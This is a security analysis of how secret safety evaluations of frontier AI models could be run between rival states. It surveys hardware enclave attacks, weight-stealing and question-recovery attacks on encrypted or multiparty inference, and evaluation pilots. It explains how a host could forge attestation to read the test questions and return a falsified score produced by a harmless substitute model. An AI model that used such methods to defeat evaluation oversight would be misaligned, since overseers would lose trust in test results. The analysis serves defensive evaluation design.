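Only an enclave is fast enough for tests in which a leading model reasons at length, writes long answers or uses tools. The secrecy of such tests therefore depends on whether the host can break into the enclave. In 2025, university researchers broke into Intel and AMD server enclaves with home-made devices that cost less than $1,000. In 2026, two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences extracted the root secret of an AMD server chip with software alone.

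### Four attacks

Intel sells two kinds of enclave, SGX for single programs and TDX for whole virtual machines. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP. All three encrypt the enclave's memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies this as a root cause shared by the recent attacks on server memory.

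These attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the memory modules and their slots. WireTap's interposer only watches the traffic, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, while Battering RAM's also interferes with it. According to Intel, the Battering RAM device makes different addresses lead to the same memory, which gives the attacker read and write access to data inside SGX. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the device costs less than 50 euros. AMD had added a check at startup after an earlier attack of this kind, but Shen and Qin (2026) note in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that Battering RAM evades such checks by changing the addresses while the machine is running.

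*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended WireTap to DDR5, a newer type of server memory. The researchers built their interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons, although an earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, which any host does. The researchers took an attestation key from an Intel machine that still had fully trusted status. AMD's newest chips can hide ciphertexts from the host's software, but this did not help, because the interposer reads them from the wires.

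| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Processors | What the researchers obtained | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon | SGX attestation key | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Physical | About $50 | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon, AMD chips with SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory, which can expose SGX attestation keys | Out of scope; Intel points to an integrity mode on newer chips |
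| TEE.fail | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | Intel attestation key valid for SGX and TDX; signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine | Out of scope |
| Root-secret extraction | Control of the host's software and firmware | Nothing special | AMD EPYC 7003 ("Milan") | The secret behind all the chip's attestation keys | No action necessary |

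The list of Intel processors for TEE.fail comes from Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang and colleagues ran their own tests on the 5th generation.

### The root secret of an AMD chip

AMD designed SEV-SNP so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger machines with new firmware. Each chip contains a root secret, and the firmware receives only a hashed version of it. Call the root secret s₂₅₅ and let each lower value be the hash of the one above:

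sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware with security version 20 gets its signing key from s₂₀. It can hash s₂₀ to compute s₁₉, but it can't reverse the hash to get s₂₁. An attacker who breaks version 20 can therefore sign reports only as version 20 or older, so the other side can reject these forgeries by refusing any report below version 21.

This protection fails if someone obtains s₂₅₅. Shen and Qin extracted it from an EPYC 7003 chip without opening the server. They could then forge valid reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not released.

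Shen and Qin's attack has two parts. The first runs unauthorised code on the small security processor inside the chip, and the second uses that code to get the root secret. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first part a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that isn't possible on modern firmware. Shen and Qin agree that the 2021 update was enough to contain the first part alone. But a host can reinstall the old firmware, because AMD can't change the code in the chip that loads it. When they reported the second part to AMD, it replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, since the attack depends on the first part.

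This reply seems weak, because the 2021 update works only if old firmware cannot reach the keys of newer versions, and the second part of the attack lets it reach them. The two governments should refuse to use this generation of chips. Later AMD chips have an added check that blocks the first part of the attack, and Shen and Qin do not claim to have extracted a root secret from those chips.

### How one key exposes the questions and falsifies the score

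The most direct use of these attacks is to read the weights or the questions from memory. Both secrets reach the enclave in encrypted form, so a host that records them on arrival needs to extract only the enclave's decryption key, a few dozen bytes, instead of copying hundreds of gigabytes. Chuang and colleagues showed how much one key can expose when they attacked Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX to keep its contracts private. They extracted a private key from one machine's enclave and used it to get the master key for the whole network.

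A stolen attestation key does more damage. Suppose the laboratory hosts the test and has extracted the attestation key from its server. It generates an encryption key on an ordinary computer, then uses the stolen key to sign a report that the encryption key belongs to an enclave running the agreed program. The report passes all the checks described at the start, so the institute sends its questions, and the laboratory reads them. The laboratory then answers them with a small, harmless model and returns a low score with a valid signature.

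The institute would see no sign of this in the exchange. Secrecy and accuracy both depend on the attestation key, so they fail together. If the institute hosted the test instead, it could use the same trick to make the laboratory hand over the key to its weights.

Chuang and colleagues tried something similar on dstack, a toolkit for running ordinary applications in TDX. They passed the checks for a language-model interface that was running with no protection by using forged Intel reports and a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer. Nothing tied the NVIDIA report to the machine that sent it, so they did not have to break the graphics processor.

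The 2023 judgement that attestation had mostly resisted practical attacks therefore no longer holds, at least when the attacker has the machine.

### What Intel and AMD promise

A vendor's threat model lists the attackers its product is meant to stop. Intel had already stated in a 2021 publication that, against someone with physical access, its server memory encryption gives limited secrecy and no protection against altered or replayed data. It therefore does not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public register of vulnerabilities. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations for TEE.fail, on the grounds that physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which credits several of the people behind Battering RAM, takes the same position.

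This exclusion has a technical reason. The older version of SGX for personal computers used encryption that produced a new ciphertext with every write, but it protected only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up this property to protect up to a terabyte. At two bytes per weight, 512 MB would hold a model with about 270 million weights, so the stronger design would be useless for a large language model. Sakurai does not think waiting for better hardware is realistic.

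*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), written by employees of the enclave company Confidential.ai, describes an odd feature of SEV-SNP's threat model. The cloud company usually both owns the machine and runs the software that manages it. The threat model assumes that the company might attack through this software but would not physically tamper with the chip or the memory. This makes sense if the main danger is a hacker or a dishonest administrator. It makes much less sense if the danger is a rival state, which would control both the software and the building and have the same motive to attack through either.

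Some attacks that need no physical access are also out of scope. AMD's *TDXRay* discusses a tool that lets a host trace which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine reads. AMD considers such side channels known and outside its threat model, and advises programmers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets.

Language models seem vulnerable to this kind of tracing. For each token, the model reads one row of its lookup table. In Llama-3-8B, each row takes up 8 kB, or two ordinary memory pages. If the lookup runs on the main processor, a laboratory could see which pages the enclave reads and use its knowledge of the table's layout to reconstruct the question token by token. The agreed program could prevent this by reading the whole table, about 1 GB, for every token. This would slow the test but probably not make it impractical.

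### What a state could add

The researchers worked in small teams with second-hand equipment and told the manufacturers what they had found. A state could buy hundreds of the same servers and practise for years. It could also use methods that destroy many chips before one succeeds, such as opening the package to probe the circuits, or disturbing the chip's power supply at a critical moment. Asad and colleagues list both among the attacks that SEV-SNP does not cover. A state would also have strong reasons to keep a successful attack secret.

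The published attacks therefore set a lower limit on what a state can do. An intelligence service can certainly carry out an attack that costs a university less than $1,000. A state may also have broken chips that no researcher has broken.

A state may also have influence over the manufacturer. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that enclaves separate who runs the chip, who secures it, and who controls the data. This separation fails if the host's government can pressure the chip company. Asad and colleagues write that users have to believe that AMD put no back door in the silicon, that it keeps its root keys safe, and that its security firmware has no exploitable flaw. They describe this as exchanging trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one.

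A government could steal a chipmaker's root keys, recruit one of its employees or order the company to cooperate. With the root keys, it could issue a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist, so it would not need to attack a real one. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so the danger is unequal if the United States is one of the two rivals. The other has to consider forged certificates even when the machine is in its own building. It may refuse the test because it cannot rule them out, even if nobody has ever forged one.

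### Guarding the machine

All three interposer attacks require someone to touch the server, so the obvious defence is to keep people away from it, as commercial data centres already do. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) treats the data centre as a disinterested third party that both sides trust. It argues that the provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue from a physical attack than it could gain.

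This argument works for a large cloud company whose customers are banks and hospitals. A state that hosts the test has no such customers to lose, and a rival's model could be worth more to it than its reputation. A commercial data centre in a neutral country would be better, but the company and the neutral government would each have to resist pressure from both rivals.

The two governments could instead watch the machine together. An enclave can finish 1,000 written answers in minutes, so the guards would need to watch one machine for perhaps a day. The procedure could go like this:

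1. The two sides buy several servers from ordinary stock in a third country and choose one at random.
2. Both delegations inspect the memory slots and install firmware that both have checked.
3. They disconnect the server from outside networks, including the one for remote administration.
4. They run the test with both delegations in the room, and destroy the processors and memory afterwards.

How the server is bought matters as much as how it is guarded. If the laboratory supplied it, the laboratory could have extracted the attestation key months earlier and removed the interposer, leaving nothing for the inspectors to find. Sakurai mentions that the owner of an SGX machine can reset information that someone might use to forge reports. This could help with Intel chips if both sides watch the reset, but it would not help with a root secret that is permanently part of the chip.

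Joint guarding seems to be the best available defense against the cheap physical attacks. It does not protect against a back door in the chip or keys stolen from the manufacturer, and inspectors may overlook a very small device. The software attack on AMD's chip also shows that guards are not enough if the host can replace the firmware from another room.

### Showing where the machine stands

Attestation shows what software is running but not where. A host could show inspectors a guarded server but send them reports from another server that it has broken into. Rezabek and colleagues close this gap by combining the enclave's report with one from a separate security chip, called a TPM, whose certificate the data centre issues. The verifier checks that both reports describe the same machine. The researchers built a prototype on Google's cloud.

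Sakurai uses a simpler method that also works across enclaves from different manufacturers. Every processor has a unique number, and the manufacturer's certificate ties this number to the processor's attestation key. The organisation that owns the machine signs a second certificate for the same number. A verifier accepts a report only if the numbers in the two certificates match. This check takes about 5 milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD has one for cloud providers.

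If a state hosts the machine, an owner's certificate proves only that the machine belongs to the adversary. Sakurai excludes supply-chain tampering and attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines.

The method becomes more useful if the rivals apply it to a server they guard together. Both delegations could record and sign the processor's number. A key stolen from any other server would then be useless, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to a different number. The two sides would only have to assume that nobody has broken this chip, rather than that nobody has broken any chip of its type. A government with the manufacturer's root keys could still issue a false certificate for the recorded number.

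The Proof of Cloud Alliance already does part of this by keeping a public register that links processor numbers to places. According to Sakurai, several independent organisations manage the register jointly, members can witness a machine in person, and a new entry needs a majority vote. Two rivals would probably each want a veto instead, since a majority could outvote either of them.

### Patching and revoking keys

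Patches can fix firmware but not circuits, and Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption of its current processors. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. Intel's integrity mode, available on 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 chips, adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But TEE.fail, which only reads memory traffic, succeeded on 5th-generation Xeon chips.

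Vendors sometimes fix problems that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that could let someone with physical access run code on the chip's security processor. AMD released updates for it starting in December 2025. The bulletin also lists a bit in the platform information that indicates the fix, which would let the other side require the update before sending any secrets.

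If a key has leaked, the manufacturer can revoke its certificate so that verifiers reject its signatures. Sakurai points out that this can take time, and lets the machine's owner revoke the certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. Both kinds of revocation depend on someone knowing about the theft. Academics publish the attacks they find, but a state that has extracted a key will use it quietly, and the attestation reports it signs with the key will look valid. A state that hosts the machine and has broken into it is also unlikely to revoke the certificate.

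Revocation also creates a political risk, because the manufacturer's government might press the company to revoke a rival's certificates during a dispute, which would stop the tests. The two sides could reduce this risk by storing, before each test, the certificates and revocation lists they accept, but they would then miss legitimate revocations issued later.

### Limiting how long secrets stay in the machine

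Limiting how long the weights and questions spend in the enclave gives the host less time to steal them. The agreed program can create a new encryption key for each test, keep it only in the enclave and erase it at the end. A host that recorded the encrypted weights should not be able to decrypt them by breaking into the chip a year later, because the key no longer exists. Destroying the hardware gives further assurance.

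This is a good defence against attacks that take longer than the test, but it does little against a host that has prepared in advance. Chuang and colleagues got the attestation key by observing only one signature. A host that already has this key can receive the secrets outside any enclave and keep them indefinitely.

Time limits also help the institute more than the laboratory. The institute can write new questions for every test and retire the old ones, so a later leak would matter mainly if the questions contained dangerous information. The laboratory can't replace its model after every test, and stolen weights could remain valuable for years.

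For this reason, the laboratory should probably agree to an enclave only on its own premises, where the weights are already present. A broken enclave would then add nothing to the laboratory's risk. The institute would face the two remaining dangers, leaked questions and a false score, so it should insist on choosing the server and keeping its own inspectors beside the machine from delivery to destruction.

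## Attacks on homomorphic and multiparty systems

With FHE or MPC, an attacker who reads the host's memory sees only ciphertexts or shares of the other side's secrets. But researchers have recovered a model's exact weights by cheating in a protocol that was supposed to hide them, and others have read private text from data that a protocol revealed in shuffled form. A state could also attack the computers, software and random numbers that the encryption depends on.

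### Stealing weights through the protocol

*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on two-party protocols that are secure only against semi-honest parties. In these protocols, the server owns the model, the client owns the input, and both hold shares of the numbers that pass between layers. In the running case, the laboratory is the server and the institute is the client. The client can add any amount to its own share without the server noticing.

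This freedom lets the client cancel the nonlinear steps. The networks use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. If a layer produces −4, ReLU normally passes 0 to the next layer. But if the client secretly adds 100 first, ReLU receives 96 and leaves it unchanged. The client then subtracts the 100, and the next layer receives −4. Without nonlinear steps, the network is a system of linear equations in the weights.

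The attack used 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack on an ordinary interface. Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues add in their slides for *MUSE* that it recovers the weights exactly and worked on networks 100 times deeper. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) explains that exact recovery is impossible through an ordinary interface because different sets of weights can give the same answers. The protocol therefore protected the weights from a cheating client less well than an ordinary interface without cryptography.

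The number of queries an attack needs depends on how much of the output the client sees. According to Chen and Fan, the *Muse* attack uses a score for every class and needs as many queries as the number of weights divided by the number of classes. Their own attack uses only the winning class and needs up to 50 queries per weight on ResNet-18, an image classifier. At these rates, an institute attacking Llama-3-8B would need about 62,500 forward passes if it saw all 128,000 token scores, and up to 400 billion if it saw only the winning token. The rates may not hold, because language models have attention and smoother nonlinear functions, but the gap is a strong reason to release only the final score.

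Malicious security prevents these attacks. *Muse* includes a protocol that checks the client's shares, and its online phase is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than the semi-honest equivalent. *SIMC 2.0* (2022) puts Muse's overall computation and communication at 15 or more times those of Delphi, a similar semi-honest system. After *Muse*, Chandran, Gupta and colleagues built the *SIMC* protocol, which aims to bring computation and communication close to the semi-honest level.

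All three systems still rely on the server to follow the rules, on the grounds that a reputable organisation usually runs it. The institute can't assume this about a rival's laboratory. Dong, Weng and colleagues note in *Fusion* that earlier studies of malicious servers do not check whether the server is using a low-quality model.

A cheating client can also change the result. *RobPI* (Xue, 2026) describes an attack that manipulates a model's output with 3 to 8 times fewer queries than attacks on ordinary interfaces need. An institute could use such an attack to make a rival's model look dangerous. Xue's defence adds noise to the model's internal values and outputs, which cuts the attack's success rate by about 92%. This defence is much weaker than malicious security, and the noise could alter a score.

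Plain FHE avoids the share-shifting attack because the institute handles no intermediate values. The attack becomes possible again if the parties convert encrypted scores into shares to choose each token, so that step needs malicious security. The institute might also cheat by submitting internal values that match no real text. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024) warns that a client who can submit such values instead of tokens could potentially learn the weights. THEMIS seems open to this, since the institute converts its own tokens into internal values. The laboratory should require a proof that the encrypted values came from real tokens.

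### Why shuffling does not hide the data

Nonlinear steps are slow in MPC, so some designers let one party compute them on unencrypted numbers that have been randomly shuffled. This makes inference tens of times faster. The designers argued that nobody could undo the shuffle, because even 100 numbers have more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders.

*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker with the weights can recover a question without undoing the permutation. The attacker can run the model on a guess, sort both the resulting numbers and the permuted ones, and check whether they match. For example, (0.3, −1.2, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3, −1.2) are identical once sorted. The numbers at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so the attacker can guess one token at a time. With a vocabulary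 of 128,000, a 50-token question then takes at most 6.4 million guesses instead of 128,000⁵⁰.

Thomas and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 texts of up to 50 tokens, with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Even when the scheme shuffled both the tokens and the numbers within each token, the attack recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of the texts perfectly, depending on the model and layer. They conclude that three published schemes, PermLLM, STIP and Centaur, are insecure.

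STIP and Centaur also relied on a statistical argument that shuffled values reveal less about the input than a single random weighted sum would. Thomas and colleagues reply that one such sum may be enough to identify the input if the attacker can calculate it for every candidate input. Neither argument for shuffling meets the standard of revealing no more than an ideal third party would, since a simulator given only the score could not produce the shuffled values.

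The danger depends on who receives these values. Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, consider PermLLM safe for people who use public models, because the user receives the values and the model's provider does not. But if the model is secret, the user may be able to steal it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, recovered close copies of the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia-70m with queries that would cost about $1 at commercial prices. Without breaking any rules, the client repeated the same question and used the protocol's tiny random rounding errors to match up the shuffled values.

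The stolen GPT-2 at first had a perplexity of 47.9, much worse than the original's 21.1, but at most six minutes of further training brought it down to 21.2. Li and colleagues tested only small models and concede that recovery becomes less accurate as models grow. But the number of queries grows with the width of the largest layer, not the total number of weights. At the same ratio of queries to width, Llama-3-8B would need about 230,000 queries, less than half the 500,000 forward passes in a test with 1,000 written answers. The laboratory would not see that the institute was repeating queries.

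Shuffling therefore fails whichever side receives the values, because the laboratory can use its own weights to read the questions and the institute may be able to steal the model. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) proposes a replacement called Cascade, which divides the tokens of a text among several parties. Cascade is meant for models with public weights, so it would not keep the laboratory's model secret.

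### Leaks from the computer that encrypts

FHE hides the questions from the laboratory's computers, but the institute's own computer has to handle them before encrypting them. Ghaleb and Buchanan (2025), in *Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption*, survey ways FHE software can leak secrets through timing, power use or radio emissions. One attack on version 3.2 of Microsoft's SEAL library used a single physical measurement to cut the number of possibilities an attacker would have to search from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁴·⁴, or about 21. *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) notes that libraries built on SEAL, such as TenSEAL, also need better protection.

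Such leaks can be devastating because someone who learns the secret noise can calculate the key, as in the attack on shared CKKS results.

The institute can defend itself fairly well. Encrypting a short question takes little computation, so it can encrypt its questions and decrypt the results on an offline computer in a shielded room. It can guard a room on its own premises much more easily than an enclave in a rival's building.

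However, if a rival's intelligence service infects this computer, it can copy the questions before encryption or change the score after decryption. A proof that the laboratory ran the agreed computation would not prevent either attack. The laboratory's weights face a similar threat, but they are on its computers whether or not there is a test.

### Libraries, random numbers and the third server

Both sides may use the same encryption library, often one from a company or research group in a single country. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists software libraries among the external dependencies through which an attacker can reach a language-model service. Across 120 studies, researchers tested defences on production services at less than half the rate for attacks, so there is little evidence of how well defences work in practice.

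A library that nobody has tampered with can still be unsafe if someone uses it carelessly. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) uses OpenFHE's default CKKS mode, which does not add the flooding noise needed to stop someone from recovering the key from shared results. A saboteur could make a library add too little noise on purpose. Ordinary tests would probably miss this, because the library would still give correct answers, and often more precise ones.

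Unlike a chip, a library is open to inspection. Each government can read the source code, compile it and write a second version independently. If both versions get the same inputs and the same random numbers during a test, they should produce identical ciphertexts.

Random numbers need separate protection, because an attacker who can predict them can work out the noise in a ciphertext or the missing share of a secret. In 2014, the US standards agency NIST withdrew the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG after reports that the National Security Agency had put a back door in it. The institute can combine random numbers from several independent sources, so the result is unpredictable as long as one of them is. It could even throw dice, since a hundred throws give about 258 bits, enough to seed a generator for the whole test.

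A third server gives attackers another target. *PermLLM* (2024) depends on a third party following the rules when it prepares random numbers, and Belikov and Fedotov write that truly independent operators are hard to find in many practical settings. If all the servers run the same operating system, one unknown flaw could let an attacker into all of them, even if they have separate owners. The neutral state should therefore use different hardware and software from both rivals.

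### Recorded ciphertexts and quantum computers

The laboratory has to receive the encrypted questions, so it can keep a copy and try to decrypt them decades later. The best-known threat is a future quantum computer. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that such a machine could factor large numbers, which would break the widely used RSA encryption. His method uses repeating patterns. For example, the powers of 2 modulo 15 are 2, 4, 8 and 1, and then they repeat. The pattern has length 4, and using half that length as the exponent gives the factors of 15, which are 2² − 1 = 3 and 2² + 1 = 5. A similar method would also break elliptic-curve encryption.

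FHE typically relies on lattice problems instead. In the toy scheme, the problem is to find the key, 7, from many pairs such as (123, 863), where 863 = 123 × 7 + 2 and the noise, 2, is unknown. The noise spoils the exact patterns that Shor's method needs, and nobody has published a quantum attack that breaks well-chosen lattice encryption. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that such encryption resists quantum attacks. FHE also makes assumptions that ordinary lattice encryption does not. For example, bootstrapping usually requires the institute to publish an encryption of its own secret key, and FHE assumes that this is safe.

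MPC combines several kinds of cryptography, and each needs its own check:

| Component | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|
| Truly random shares | None, as long as the attacker lacks the other shares |
| Oblivious transfer | Can expose recorded secrets if it uses elliptic curves; lattice versions exist |
| Garbled circuits and function-secret-sharing keys | Speeds up guessing, so the parties should use longer keys |
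| Triples made with encryption | Depends on the encryption; lattice schemes should resist |
| Signatures based on elliptic curves | Allows new forgeries but doesn't expose old secrets |

Enclaves have this weakness too. If the institute sends its questions to the enclave under elliptic-curve encryption, anyone who records the traffic could eventually decrypt it, even if the two sides destroy the server. They can avoid this by using ML-KEM, a lattice-based method that NIST standardised in 2024.

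Later decryption is probably a greater risk to the institute than to the laboratory. A model may be obsolete in ten years, but a question that contains a method for making a pathogen could still be dangerous. The institute should leave such details out of its questions wherever the test can work without them.

### What each kind of attack would cost

In this table, a session is one complete test. For FHE, the laboratory runs the computation with unencrypted weights and the institute holds the only key, except where the table specifies a shared key. The MPC column assumes malicious security, which few systems for language models offer.

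| What the state can do | Enclave | FHE | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control the host | Loses secrecy and correctness in every session that accepts the stolen attestation key; undetected | Loses correctness in any session the host falsifies, undetected without a sound proof or a repeated run; can lose secrecy if the host sees the institute's reactions | One server reveals only its own data and shares; tampering stops that session, so the other side detects it |
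| Influence a vendor | A chipmaker can expose secrets and falsify scores in all sessions on its chips; undetected | A weakened library loses secrecy in all sessions that use it; undetected unless an audit finds the flaw | A weakened library can lose secrecy and correctness in all sessions that use it; undetected unless an audit finds the flaw |
| Compromise a party's own computer | Loses that party's secrets in every session until someone removes the intruder; often undetected | At the institute, loses the questions, the key and the true score in every session until then; often undetected | Loses that party's secrets, and possibly correctness, in every session until then; often undetected |
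| Arrange collusion | Host and chipmaker together can break secrecy and correctness in all sessions; undetected | With one key holder, nothing; with a shared key, enough holders can read every session stored under it; undetected | With two rival parties, nothing; with three servers, two can read every session whose shares they kept and may falsify scores; undetected |
| Break the cryptography later | Loses secrecy in all recorded sessions that used the broken encryption; past scores stand; undetected | Loses the questions in all recorded sessions; past scores stand; undetected | Loses secrecy in recorded sessions that used the broken component; truly random shares stay safe; past scores stand; undetected |

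## Pilots with real organisations

In 2026, two organisations tested one of Google's commercial language models on questions that Google was not supposed to see. They used a GPU enclave in Google's own cloud. A 2024 trial had tried a similar procedure with a public model and public questions. MPC and FHE trials have used much smaller models, mostly image classifiers.

Everyone in these pilots wanted the test to work, and nobody tried to break into the machine. The pilots can therefore show whether two organisations can agree on a computation and run it, but not whether an enclave would withstand a host trying to extract the secrets.

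### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for analysing data its users cannot see, ran the 2024 trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, for AISI's secret questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100.

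Each organisation kept its asset on its own server and offered a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock versions and submitted it through OpenMined's PySyft software, along with rules for how the code could use the real assets and who would get the output. Both organisations read the code and could check the attestation themselves before signing their approval. The model and the questions went to the enclave only after both had signed. The researcher received the results, and the enclave shut down.

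Writing and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Only 71 seconds of this went on moving the assets, running the model and returning the results. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a less precise figure of under two hours for the run itself. The test had only five questions, so neither figure is much use for estimating how long a real test would take. The 28 minutes also don't seem to include the time each organisation needed to get permission for the trial.

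The trial kept less secret than a real test would have to, since Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code and the outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture. Participants also found the process showed them too much technical detail, and some wanted something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser. That would be a mistake for rivals, because they would have to trust the software that displays the icon. Two governments would want their own experts to check the technical detail.

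Beers and Toner conclude that researchers have already solved the fundamental problems, and that testing the largest models is now a matter of engineering. This may be true for a company and a friendly government, but it seems too optimistic if the host is hostile, because server enclaves are vulnerable to cheap physical attacks.

### Gemini and the unreleased questions

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the Google pilot on 27 August 2026. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute that works on verifying claims about AI.

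AVERI used questions from MLCommons, which produces the AILuminate safety benchmark. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute wrote its own questions to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Trask and colleagues describe the procedure roughly as follows:

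1. The model owner and the evaluator agree to work together and prepare their code, weights and questions.
2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions.
5. Each side uploads its assets and code, and may black out secret parts of the code.
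6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves or rejects it.
7. The enclave runs the code once both sides have approved it, and sends the result to whichever side they have chosen, or to both.

The only special privilege of whoever launches the enclave is being able to switch it off. This could matter if the two sides treat an interrupted run as a failed test. If the institute launches the enclave, the laboratory can't stop the run with a command, but whoever controls the building can still cut the power.

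In the AVERI test, the model's answers left the enclave, not just a score. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. Google therefore revealed about as much of the model's output as it would have through its ordinary interface, and had to trust AVERI's grading. This was a small concession for a model that Google already sells to the public, but a laboratory that let a rival test an unreleased model this way would reveal every answer in full to that rival.

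Trask and colleagues report no scores or running times. The pilot was meant to prevent models from doing well on questions they have already seen, so it would have been useful to compare Gemini's scores on the reserve questions with its scores on similar published ones. Much lower scores on the reserve questions would have suggested that the published ones had leaked into its training data.

Google calls the model "frontier class", which seems overstated for a model from its Lite series that ran on a single H100. Trask and colleagues leave tests on multi-chip clusters to future work. They also say computing speed is no longer the main obstacle. Legal agreements and code review took more effort, and both would probably be harder between rival states, which have no common court to enforce an agreement.

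### When the model's owner runs the cloud

In this pilot, the enclave was supposed to hide the questions from Google, which owned the model and also ran the cloud hosting the enclave. The usual case for trusting an enclave assumes that the cloud company has no stake in the secrets, which was not true here.

Three limitations that Trask and colleagues acknowledge make this more serious:

- Gemini's software uses Google's own secret functions, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code that handled its questions, and the enclave could not restrict all of it to approved functions. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.
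- Outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build includes a private signing key. They can read the source code and compare the hash with the value that Google publishes.
- Google's services sign and verify the attestation report.

In principle, Google could have cheated without breaking an Intel or Nvidia chip, by signing a report for a machine with no protection or by hiding a leak in the code that AVERI could not read.

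Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the responses either. It would be more accurate to say Google could not have seen the prompts or responses without deceiving its partners. Both statements come from participants in the pilot. OpenMined supplied the software, and half of the 30 people who wrote the technical paper on the pilot list Google as an affiliation.

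The enclave was still better than an ordinary promise to keep no records. Many leaks are accidents, such as when a company's logs end up in its training data. The enclave should prevent these even if the model's owner runs the cloud. A curious employee would also need help from the people who control the attestation service or the hidden code to see the data. This probably deals with the main danger when a company and an evaluator broadly trust each other. But it would offer little protection from a rival state that ordered all these people to cooperate.

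The arrangement helped protect Google's weights, which never left its own computers. But in the procedure above, the evaluator makes all its checks remotely, with no inspectors at the server.

The 2024 trial separated the roles better. Anthropic supplied the model, Microsoft ran the cloud, and services run by Microsoft and Nvidia checked the attestation. But neither the model nor the questions were secret. Neither project therefore put a secret language model on a machine outside the model owner's control, as the laboratory would have to do if the institute or a neutral state were the host.

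To test how well an enclave resists a hostile host, the organisers would have to give a skilled team control of the machine, plant secrets in the enclave and reward the team for stealing them. If the team succeeded, the two governments would know not to use that design. A failed attempt would show only that this team had not found a way in with the time and money it had.

### Linking the score to the model in use

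A pilot can run without problems and still test a different model from the one people use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to link the tested model to the one in use. The researchers, all at the University of Cambridge, built a prototype themselves, so this was a technical demonstration rather than a trial between organisations.

In their design, an enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record in a public log. The record contains the score, along with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. To offer the model to the public later, the owner loads the weights into another enclave, which hashes them and stops if the hash differs from the one in the log. Each answer then comes with a signature that links it to the tested model and its score.

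This would stop a laboratory from passing a test with one model and selling another under the same certificate, but it would not stop the laboratory from running another model in secret.

The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no graphics processors and little memory, so Schnabl and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks in the enclave. They repeated the tests without an enclave, and again on a graphics processor with the 16-bit model.

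| | Enclave, 4-bit model | No enclave, 4-bit model | Graphics processor, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Right answers on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

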